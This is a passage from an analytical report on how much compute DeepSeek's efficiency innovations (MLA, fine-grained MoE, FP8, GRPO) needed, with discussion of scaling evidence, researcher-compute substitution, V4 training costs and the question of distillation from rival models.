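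The multiplier clearly gives too low a figure for GRPO. Applied to the main run in DeepSeekMath, it gives fewer than 2,000 GPU-hours, but DeepSeek's later reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-32B needed more than four fifths as much arithmetic as R1-Zero. At R1-Zero's efficiency, that later run would have used more than 80,000 GPU-hours, and even more on A100s. Including it would raise the lower estimate for the four innovations by about 6 percent.

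## Whether such ideas can be found with small experiments

Most of DeepSeek's published research compute went into a few large test models. A developer with fewer chips could have skipped those large models if small models reliably show which ideas are good, but researchers disagree about whether they do.

Josephson (2025), a research manager at the University of Chicago, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most valuable improvements help only in large training runs, so a developer without a big cluster would struggle to find or confirm them. Josephson puts V3's most important innovations in this group. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research organisation Forethought, disagrees. According to Josephson, Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though there are fewer runs at the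 largest scale.

Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at the leading companies. DeepSeek's tests fit that description. One training run of its 16-billion-parameter test model cost about $31,000, far less than training V3 but more than the entire published budget of the Swiss FP8 study.

### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare improvements, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain:

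gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs

where both methods reach the same performance. In DeepSeek's small mixture-of-experts (MoE) trials, GShard needed 5.8 trillion FLOP per 2,048 tokens to match the loss that DeepSeekMoE reached with 4.3 trillion. The gain was 5.8 / 4.3 = 1.35. In the large trials, DeepSeek's half-active model beat GShard with 65 percent of the compute, so the gain was at least 1 / 0.65 = 1.54.

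One small experiment is enough to measure a method's gain if that gain is the same at every scale. If the gain grows with compute, a small experiment understates it, and a method that looks useless in a small model may be valuable in a large one.

Compute-equivalent gain counts only training FLOP, so it misses some benefits. FP8 does the same operations faster, and multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory when the model answers users, so both have a gain of about one. Evidence about these gains is therefore more directly relevant to MoE than to FP8 or MLA.

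### A test at two small sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. They tested several of them in models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and calculated an innovation's gain as 50,000 divided by the number of steps the modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. With rotary position embedding, the smaller model needed about 26,700 steps, a gain of 1.87.

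| Change | Classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention (same arithmetic, less memory traffic) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps a layer's numbers in a standard range) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
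| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three combined | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two dependent methods hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one, which fits the classification. But the combined gain from the three "independent" methods fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so their benefit also depended on scale in this test.

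Some of the numbers also conflict. With sparse attention, the larger model reached a loss of 3.418, clearly better than the unmodified model's 3.542. By the paper's definition, its gain should be above one, but the table gives 0.96. The entries for multi-query attention conflict in the same way. If the losses are right, both methods improved with size even more than the table shows, but this is too uncertain to rely on. A twofold difference in size is also too small to support confident predictions about models a thousand times larger.

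Sanderson and colleagues call multi-query attention compute-dependent because its memory savings matter more in bigger models. That classification rests mostly on the method's use after training, so it reflects where the method is most useful but doesn't show that finding it takes a lot of compute. In the 2019 paper that introduced it, the method already made a translation model generate tokens twelve times faster, cutting the time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds.

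Sanderson and colleagues also class MoE as compute-dependent, but they didn't test it. They estimate its gain as 7x based on Google's Switch Transformer, and as 11x based on the GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The 11x figure includes the effects of every other difference between those two models, including FP8 and the training data. They acknowledge this and consider the 7x figure more reliable.

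### How much past progress depended on scale

An earlier study estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with individual innovations removed to see where this gain came from. They could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

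They then measured how the gap between old and new methods changes with compute. The main comparison was between the Transformer and the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They fitted each design's results with a curve of the form

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that no model can get below on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows, so the Transformer's lead keeps widening. Its gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4.

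Extending these curves to 2023 compute levels gives the following breakdown. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | |

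The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88 percent of the total. This is the best evidence for Josephson's position, but it involves a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and, by the rule of six, took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the table is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 65,000 times as much. If the difference between the exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860, depending on the direction. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the total across that range.

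These ideas may have taken little compute to find, even if the breakdown is right. A Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which takes three seconds on one GPU at V3's training speed. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much, or about 23 seconds. The Transformer's lead is therefore obvious in runs that take under half a minute on one GPU, and a few more runs at different sizes show that it grows with scale.

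(Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. Gundlach and colleagues knew which settings suit a Transformer, and point out that it took the field years to work out how best to scale one.)

The other scale-dependent change shows how small runs can mislead. In 2020, an OpenAI study recommended using most additional compute to enlarge the model. Under its advice, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. The two recommendations give similar results in the range OpenAI tested, then diverge as compute grows.

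Barnett estimates that the Chinchilla experiments took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $170,000 at V3's speed. Later researchers traced OpenAI's error partly to its small models, but also to leaving some parameters out of the count and using the same warm-up period for every run. More careful small experiments might therefore have found a better answer and made some of the Chinchilla compute unnecessary.

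Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from different changes overlap. Four updates to the Transformer would have given a combined gain of 3.55x if their separate gains multiplied, but together they gave only 1.33x. DeepSeek's published tests mostly compare one change at a time with a baseline, so multiplying their results would probably overstate the changes' combined benefit to V3.

This history may also be a poor guide for developers with a fixed amount of compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers may have found so many methods that favour large scale because their compute was growing. With a fixed budget, they might have looked for and found different methods.

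The other reason is that more compute makes scale-dependent ideas easier to recognise, a point raised in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* from August 2026. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin. If so, a large cluster can partly replace insight, because a researcher with more compute needs less judgement to see which idea is better.

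### Half the innovations under a strict cap

In Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations, total compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that took a negligible number of FLOP. The speed of the hardware that researchers used grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments nearly doubled each year.

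This could mean that good ideas are taking more compute to find, or simply that researchers use the chips they have. Barnett finds that teams with faster hardware also used more FLOP, which we would expect in either case.

Barnett then asks how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. Either a cap at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically and that US chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. Josephson expects export controls to slow progress, because they make it harder to find and confirm the ideas that need scale.

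Barnett's count gives every innovation the same weight, so a tool for splitting text into tokens counts as much as the Transformer. This would mislead if the innovations that took the most compute matter most. Half of the 36 took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost about $1,600 at V3's speed. The published experiments for MLA, DeepSeekMoE and FP8-LM, an earlier system that DeepSeek built on, each took over a hundred times that much compute. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have allowed half of the 36 innovations but ruled out all three of these sets of experiments at the scale the researchers used.

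But the most valuable innovation can also be among those that needed the least compute. The Transformer accounts for 72 percent of the progress in Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown, and the compute used to develop it would have been well under either cap. Weighting innovations by importance could therefore make a cap look more or less harmful than Barnett's count does. He suggests estimating each innovation's compute-equivalent gain as future work.

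We can learn even less about DeepSeek from the hardware limit, because Barnett has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and DeepSeek's five are not among them. By our calculation, eight H100s running at V3's training speed would need 17 days for the 14 smallest DeepSeekMoE trials, 500 days for all the published DeepSeekMoE experiments, and almost two years for the MLA experiments. A team with only eight H100s could have found the better MoE design, but could not have repeated DeepSeek's large tests in time to be useful.

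If the trends continue to 2028, Barnett expects the median innovation to involve 10²⁴ FLOP (again leaving out the negligible ones) and hardware as fast as 1,000 H100s.

### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

Economists approach the question through the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company minimizing its research costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 0, the ratio stays the same, because researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions. If σ is 1, the ratio doubles and the split of the budget doesn't change. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a company can replace compute with researchers fairly easily. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute.

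Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic equation is

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

and it gives σ = 2.58. A halving of the relative price of compute would lead to six times as much compute per researcher, so the two look like strong substitutes.

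Their other version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. It measures research compute in experiments near the size of the company's largest model:

number of experiments = research compute / compute for the main training runs

This gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would mean that researchers and compute are almost perfect complements.

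The results disagree because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose. If a FLOP becomes half as expensive but the largest model needs ten times as many, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. Over the period, companies shifted their spending from wages towards compute. If compute is priced by the FLOP, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, which suggests that compute can substitute for researchers. If it is priced by the full-size experiment, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

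The second version seems closer to how DeepSeek tested V3's methods, since its test models were much larger than those in the 2024 MoE trials. But the data behind it are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That fixes in advance the number of full-size experiments, one of the inputs whose effect they want to measure. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, which would be nine times as much as its final runs used.

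The first version isn't robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes. The data include only 27 observations, at most two of them from DeepSeek.

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. The paper proposes that AI companies give teams random amounts of staff and compute, or at least ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as much of either. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes a similar proposal and also suggests directly testing whether methods that work in small runs work in large ones.

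Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of research spending. If σ is exactly 1, this implies

research effort = compute^(2/3) × staff^(1/3)

and a company with half as much compute would need four times as many researchers to keep up. Substitution is possible on these assumptions, but expensive.

Better ideas could still speed up progress a lot if compute and research labor are only mild complements. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is about 0.83, and an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers using today's compute would speed up progress about 30-fold. If σ were zero, they would not speed it up at all. The available data can't distinguish between these cases.

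### The four innovations

The experiments behind V3 and R1 give more specific evidence. Each cost in the table is for one training run at V3's speed, with two exceptions. The first FP8 test is a single multiplication, and the last GRPO figure comes from DeepSeek's own accounts.

| Innovation | Where a first signal could appear | What it took to trust the idea | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
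| MLA | 2.9-billion-parameter model, $2,800 | 7 billion parameters or more, about $70,000 per trillion tokens | FLOP |
| Fine-grained MoE | 2-billion-parameter model, $340 | 145-billion-parameter model, $53,000 | FLOP for the design, linked GPUs for its speed |
| FP8 | One matrix multiplication, less than a cent | About a trillion tokens, $31,000 to $183,000 | FLOP, on chips that support FP8 |
| GRPO | 1.3-billion-parameter mathematical model, $240 | R1-Zero, $202,000 | A strong base model |

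A researcher can calculate how much memory MLA saves before training anything. Small training runs give only a vague indication of how it affects model quality, as the mixed results at 1.5 and 2.9 billion parameters showed.

DeepSeek noticed the weakness of multi-query attention in a 7-billion-parameter model, so a cautious developer would want a comparison of at least that size. The comparison needs two runs, and each would take 64 H800s about three weeks on a trillion tokens. This is a lot of compute for a university, but it doesn't require thousands of linked GPUs. Trusting MLA in a model as large as V3 still meant extrapolating well beyond any test of this size, and beyond the larger tests that DeepSeek appears to have run.

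Fine-grained MoE is the clearest case of an idea that a small team could have found. The $340 trials ranked the designs in the right order, and the large runs didn't change DeepSeek's choice.

It is less clear whether the advantage of MoE over dense models grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2, based on earlier papers. Forethought thinks this is too low and cites one study that puts the gain at 7 for 10²² FLOP and another that puts it at 20 for 10²⁰. Both studies find that the gain keeps rising with scale.

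DeepSeek's own results lie in between and show no clear rise in the gain with scale. In the small trials, a dense model needed 5.7 times as much compute as the MoE model to reach almost the same loss. In the large ones, the half-active MoE model beat the dense model's loss with 18 percent of the compute, at least a 5.5-fold gain. These figures are probably too high, because DeepSeek trained each pair on the same amount of text, and a smaller dense model trained on more text might have done as well with less compute.

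Even with the right design, a developer without a large cluster would have had trouble turning the saved FLOP into saved time, because engineers can't fully test V3's communication on a few servers.

Someone with the right chip who knows what to look for can get a first signal about FP8 training at almost no cost, but that signal can't rule out a failure late in training. The earlier 7-billion-parameter run diverged after about 200 billion tokens, and repeating it would cost about $14,000. DeepSeek's small FP8 model trained for more than six times as many tokens.

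A developer willing to take some risk might have stopped there and saved the $183,000 spent on the large model. Nvidia's later tests of number formats suggest that this would have been risky, because the harm appeared only in the larger model. FP8's risk grows with scale. Its potential speedup is visible early, although measuring it for a whole training system requires a cluster like the one used for the final run.

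Finding the GRPO algorithm took little compute, but discovering its use for long reasoning took more. A team with only small general-purpose models, like the two DeepSeek started with, would probably have given up on using it that way.

Forethought thinks it rather likely that reinforcement learning on checkable answers depends strongly on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. It says a clean test is difficult because this training comes last, after the developer has made many choices about data and pre-training that also affect the result.

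For GRPO, the scale of the base model matters most. V3's pre-training took 26 times as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's training. Linked GPUs are also necessary, if only because V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. But developers don't have to train their own base model. The DAPO researchers started from Alibaba's freely available Qwen2.5-32B, so they could study reasoning without paying for pre-training.

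## What DeepSeek's record to 2026 says about insight and scale

In the almost two years from V3 to late 2026, DeepSeek built models with far fewer chips than its American rivals used. People cite its results in support of three claims: that a developer can match an existing capability with little compute, that it can find new efficiency methods with little compute, and that it can lead the field without large clusters. Evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others, since a company could reproduce last year's best model with a tenth of the compute and still be a year behind the leaders.

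### V4 used three times the compute of V3

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in large and small versions in April 2026, and V4.1-Flash in September. *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) give the parameter and token counts, so we can apply the rule of six.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pre-training FLOP | Cost at V3's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.3 million |
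| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $4.0 million |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $16 million |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | $7.0 million |

(V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion parameters per token while it reads a prompt. The table uses 16 billion because during training the model has to predict every token.)

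V4-Pro took three times as much compute to train as V3, mostly because DeepSeek more than doubled the amount of training text. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would have needed 160 days to train V4-Pro. DeepSeek's progress after V3 therefore came partly from scale, so its record doesn't cleanly separate the effect of ideas from the effect of compute.

V4 also introduced plenty of new ideas. It keeps fine-grained experts, FP8 and GRPO, but replaces multi-head latent attention (MLA) with two methods designed for very long texts. MLA stores a compressed vector for each token. Compressed Sparse Attention also merges the vectors of neighbouring tokens, and each new token reads only the most relevant merged vectors. Heavily Compressed Attention merges many more tokens into each vector, but each new token reads all the merged vectors. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the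 FLOP per generated token and 10 percent of the KV cache, compared with V3.2, an intermediate model.

Another change concerns how layers pass information on. A layer normally adds its output to its input. An earlier method called hyper-connections carries several parallel streams through the model instead:

new X = B X + C F(A X)

Here X holds the streams and F is the layer. A determines what the layer reads, C determines where its output goes, and B mixes the streams. B can also amplify the signal, and a 10 percent increase in every layer would make the signal grow 2.6-fold over 10 layers but about 300-fold over 60. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many layers. It therefore forces the entries of B to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to one, so B can redistribute the signal but not amplify it. The problem might never have appeared in a small,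 shallow test model.

### V4.1-Flash caught up with V4-Pro on less than half the compute

V4.1-Flash compresses its cache further. Several layers share one set of compressed keys and values, which the model stores as 4-bit numbers. This part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, 79 times less than V3's 70,272. The model also keeps a fixed-size cache for the most recent tokens. The upper 20 of its 40 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of the lower 20, so most of a prompt can skip the upper half. Generating a token after a million others takes only a quarter more arithmetic than after 4,000.

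These changes mostly make the model cheaper to serve, but DeepSeek also reports a gain in training. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash was about as good as V4-Pro at knowledge, reasoning and programming, and 5 to 10 percent better on held-out tests. By the count above, it needed 45 percent as much training FLOP as V4-Pro, a compute-equivalent gain of 2.2 in five months.

That would be a fast pace if it lasted, but the comparison comes from DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek also attributes part of the gain to better training data rather than architecture.

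V4.1-Flash also drops Heavily Compressed Attention, five months after DeepSeek introduced it. If efficiency methods last such a short time, a developer has to keep experimenting to find new ones.

### Three months behind, or eighteen?

*DeepSeek-V4* puts V4-Pro about 3 to 6 months behind the best models at reasoning. The model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests and fell slightly short of their successors, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. ChinaTalk's reviewers wrote in *DeepSeek V4* that the gap felt larger to them.

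DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, gave a less flattering estimate a month later. According to leaked minutes of his investor meeting, reported by the news service Yicai (Zhang, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*), DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind and aims to narrow the gap to three to six. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports that Liang put the Chinese industry 6 to 18 months behind.

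These numbers may measure different things. *DeepSeek-V4* compares released models on public tests, while Liang may have been thinking of models that American companies had not yet released, or of abilities that those tests miss. He was also asking investors for money to close the gap. But he had little reason to invent a large gap, and the figure in *DeepSeek-V4* covers only reasoning, so his range seems a better guide to the overall gap.

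None of these figures is an independent measurement. In early April 2026, a few weeks before V4 came out, Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks showed open models trailing the frontier by a roughly constant interval.

The gap had not closed by September. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports results on a par with closed models on widely used tests of AI agents, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1. But it also reports that much larger models remain ahead on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, such as those in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and in working with images overall.

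### The argument from scarcity

The best evidence that ideas can replace chips still comes from DeepSeek's rise in early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, compared with perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the OpenAI reasoning model it nearly matched. The o1 figure is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or training data. V3 is easier to compare. Training it took less than a tenth of the GPU-hours used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and it performed as well or better. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that models would keep improving even if compute stopped growing, and that export controls can't fully stop a country from building models near the frontier.

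A shortage of chips might even help innovation. Epoch AI suggests that scarcity pushes companies towards risky "moonshots", ideas that could save a lot of compute but may well fail. A developer with much larger training runs loses more when a run fails, so it may prefer proven methods.

This argument is incomplete, because the reward also grows with the size of the run. Suppose an untested design is equally likely to halve the cost of training or ruin the run. A company would risk losing $5 million to save $2.5 million on a $5 million run, and risk losing $50 million to save $25 million on a $50 million run. The possible loss is twice the possible saving in both cases. Scarcity changes the choice only if the small company can't reach its goal any other way, or if a delay would hurt the large one more.

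In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang gives investors a simpler explanation, that American companies never learn to keep costs low because they don't have to. 李 and 温 quote him as saying that a commercial company has little reason to make its models very efficient, since low costs would leave it less to charge for. That reason is doubtful, because a company that cuts its costs can keep its prices the same and earn more.

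Scarcity may also lead researchers to different kinds of ideas, as Barnett suggests, and DeepSeek's work on long texts could be an example. But the leading American companies publish few of their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek found something its rivals had missed or something they already used.

Liang's remarks about research compute are consistent if having an idea takes few chips and testing it takes many. He said that free exploration "doesn't burn cards" and compared it to a lucky dip that anyone can reach into. In 虎嗅网's summary of the minutes, *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), however, he attributes even the difference in talent between China and America to China's researchers having fewer chances to run experiments. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts research followed this pattern, starting with $340 trials and moving to runs that cost over a hundred times as much.

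### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Dario Amodei argued in his January 2025 essay that V3's cost fit an existing trend of falling training costs. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, and said V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He allowed another factor of two because V3 was somewhat weaker than the models people compared it with. After a full year of progress at that rate, V3 could therefore have cost an eighth as much as those models without being unusual.

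His own figures are consistent with this. If "a few tens of millions" of dollars for Claude 3.5 Sonnet means $30 million to $50 million, V3's final training run cost between a fifth and a ninth as much.

An early-2025 essay from Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion using a slower trend, in which the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, compute would have fallen by a factor of only 1.6 in the five months between Llama 3.1 and V3, so V3's tenfold reduction relative to Llama looks less ordinary.

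Much of the difference comes from comparing V3 with Llama, which is a dense model. In DeepSeek's own tests, a mixture-of-experts model needed 28.5 percent of the compute of an equally good dense one. Removing that factor of 3.5 leaves a gain of about a factor of three, or one year of progress. V3 was therefore probably somewhat ahead of the trend when it appeared, but by much less than a factor of ten.

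Amodei's argument shows that V3 continued an existing trend, in which the cost of a given ability falls three- or fourfold a year. That fall comes largely from ideas, so his argument doesn't diminish their importance. Keeping up with the trend on a small cluster was still an achievement for DeepSeek.

The leaked minutes contain a bolder figure. According to Zhang, DeepSeek believes it gets results comparable to those of the leading American companies 12 to 18 months later, with about a twentieth of their computing power. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, waiting that long reduces it by a factor of three to five. The remaining factor of four to seven would have to come from DeepSeek's greater efficiency, from help such as training on other models' outputs, or from comparing computing totals that cover different uses. American companies, for example, use many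 of their chips to serve customers.

### What Liang says DeepSeek can't afford

Liang told investors that all the differences between China and America in talent, models and applications come down to compute, and he doesn't claim that DeepSeek has found a way around it. He said that DeepSeek chose the size of its models because its resources allowed nothing larger, and that it hasn't come close to the point where further scaling stops helping.

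Liang estimated that the largest models now use about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. American companies don't confirm such figures. A model of that size trained on V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 16 times as much as V4-Pro. Liang thought that training one would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting research. He said DeepSeek couldn't afford it even if it spent all of the 50 billion yuan it had just raised.

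Cunningham (2026) estimates in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that 50,000 GB300s could in theory finish a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days, so the larger model would take about a month. At $70,000 each, the chips would cost $3.5 billion, less than half of the 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). On these figures, Liang's claim seems too strong for the training run alone. It is easier to believe if such models train on far more text, if restricted chips cost DeepSeek much more, or if he meant the whole programme. Cunningham thinks the final run may take a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model. Liang also said that DeepSeek couldn't afford to run such a model even if it built one.

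His figure for Huawei chips, however, is probably too low, because it assumes that four of them equal one GB300. Cunningham finds this reasonable for answering users, but estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much useful work as a Huawei chip in large training runs. That would mean 400,000 to 500,000 Huawei chips.

Compute can't explain the whole gap with American companies. Liang told investors that the gap in post-training comes mainly from a lack of high-quality labelled data, which American companies began to collect earlier. Money and chips can't quickly fix that shortage. He said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on it, and he expected China to handle the problem fairly well within a year.

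### The $7.4 billion

DeepSeek relied on Liang's own money for its first three years. In late May 2026 it closed its first outside funding round, raising 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about $54 billion before the new money. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, and the other investors included Tencent and a state-backed AI fund. The amount raised is about 1,300 times the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for V3.

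Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported in The Information that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted the fundraising, and that DeepSeek planned a second round of the same size. DeepSeek then told investors that it was suspending the second round, according to Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026).

A company that could stay competitive through ideas alone would have less need for billions of dollars, but the money wasn't only for chips. Liang told investors that keeping his team together was the one interest he wouldn't compromise on, and that the funding round had greatly reduced the risk of losing people. Rivals that offer valuable shares can lure researchers away from any company, however little compute it needs.

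### Why cheaper training can mean more chips

Epoch AI argued in an early-2025 essay that more efficient training increases the demand for chips. Better methods raise the performance a company can expect from a training run of any size, which makes the largest runs more worthwhile. Cheaper AI can also replace more of other inputs, above all human labour, which increases total spending on AI.

Training on another model's outputs mostly helps developers catch up. But Epoch AI expects V3's methods, such as MLA and its new way of balancing experts, to work even at the largest scales, so companies with big clusters would also benefit from them.

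The historical data fit this view. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold over a decade in which methods steadily improved. That doesn't prove that efficiency caused the rise, since better chips and commercial success also contributed. Epoch AI notes that American spending on computers grew to about 1 percent of the economy by 2000, then fell as a share of the economy even though computers kept improving. Demand for AI could level off in the same way if the technology never gets much beyond chatbots.

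DeepSeek's behavior fits Epoch AI's argument. Liang said lower costs let the company train larger models on the same chips, and V4-Pro used three times as much compute as V3.

### Three ways to catch up

In its 2026 essay, Epoch AI asks whether a developer can make up for having a tenth of its rivals' compute. It could invent methods faster, copy its rivals' methods, or train on their models' outputs. Any of these closes the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one, because if both become twice as efficient, the larger one still has ten times the compute.

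Epoch AI doubts that smaller developers invent faster. Companies with a lot of compute can test more ideas, and they developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and the first reasoning models. They also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. This pay gap makes it hard to tell how much of the larger companies' success comes from chips and how much from the people they can attract.

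Copying can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1's release. Just knowing that something is possible helps, because it justifies the effort. But a copied method still needs a new training run of perhaps three months, and the leaders make further progress in that time. The leaders can also copy DeepSeek, which makes this easy by publishing its weights and methods.

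Epoch AI tentatively concludes that training on rivals' outputs could reduce the compute needed several-fold, but that all three together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It doesn't rule out an exception, especially after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

### How much DeepSeek borrowed

The three ways of catching up may also explain DeepSeek's success. Copying played a part, since 12 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3 came from outside DeepSeek. Seven of those 12 came at least partly from the United States, and the others came from Britain, Germany, Singapore and another Chinese company.

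DeepSeek's five entries also overstate its originality. Two of them, multi-token prediction and fill-in-the-middle, are DeepSeek's own tests of ideas that appear among the 12. That leaves MLA, fine-grained experts and the new load-balancing method. For V4, DeepSeek again adapted ideas that started elsewhere, namely hyper-connections and the Muon training algorithm.

DeepSeek could build V3 with so little research compute because it borrowed 12 ideas from others. Those ideas were public, and Meta knew most of them when it trained Llama 3.1, so borrowing can't explain why DeepSeek did better than others who had access to the same ideas. Its advantage must have come from its own three additions, its engineering, its data, or its choice of a mixture-of-experts design.

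### Training on other models' answers

The most contested explanation is that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models, a practice often called distillation. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models.

Training on another model's outputs can be a powerful shortcut, as the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's examples show. Those examples came to only about 4 billion tokens. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, but Epoch gives no comparable figure for DeepSeek. The benefit shrinks with the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, and models trained on its outputs scored 72.6 percent with 32 billion parameters, 55.5 percent with 7 billion and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion.

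In the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek said that V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not added such material on purpose. This account is plausible for text collected in 2024, but outsiders can't check it without the data. If it is true, V3 may have learned something from OpenAI's models by accident.

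There are two reasons to doubt that distillation explains most of DeepSeek's results. First, R1-Zero improved fivefold on AIME during training with no examples to imitate. V3's base model may have picked up some reasoning from the web, but that can't account for such a large gain. Second, the compute needed to process data doesn't depend on where the data came from. Other models' answers could make V3 better for a given number of tokens, but they couldn't reduce its GPU-hours per trillion tokens or shrink its KV cache. Other developers have also adopted MLA and found that it works.

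Distillation could therefore have raised DeepSeek's scores and made the company look closer to the frontier than its own research would have brought it. But it is a much weaker explanation of the efficiency methods.

### Blackwell fingerprints in V4

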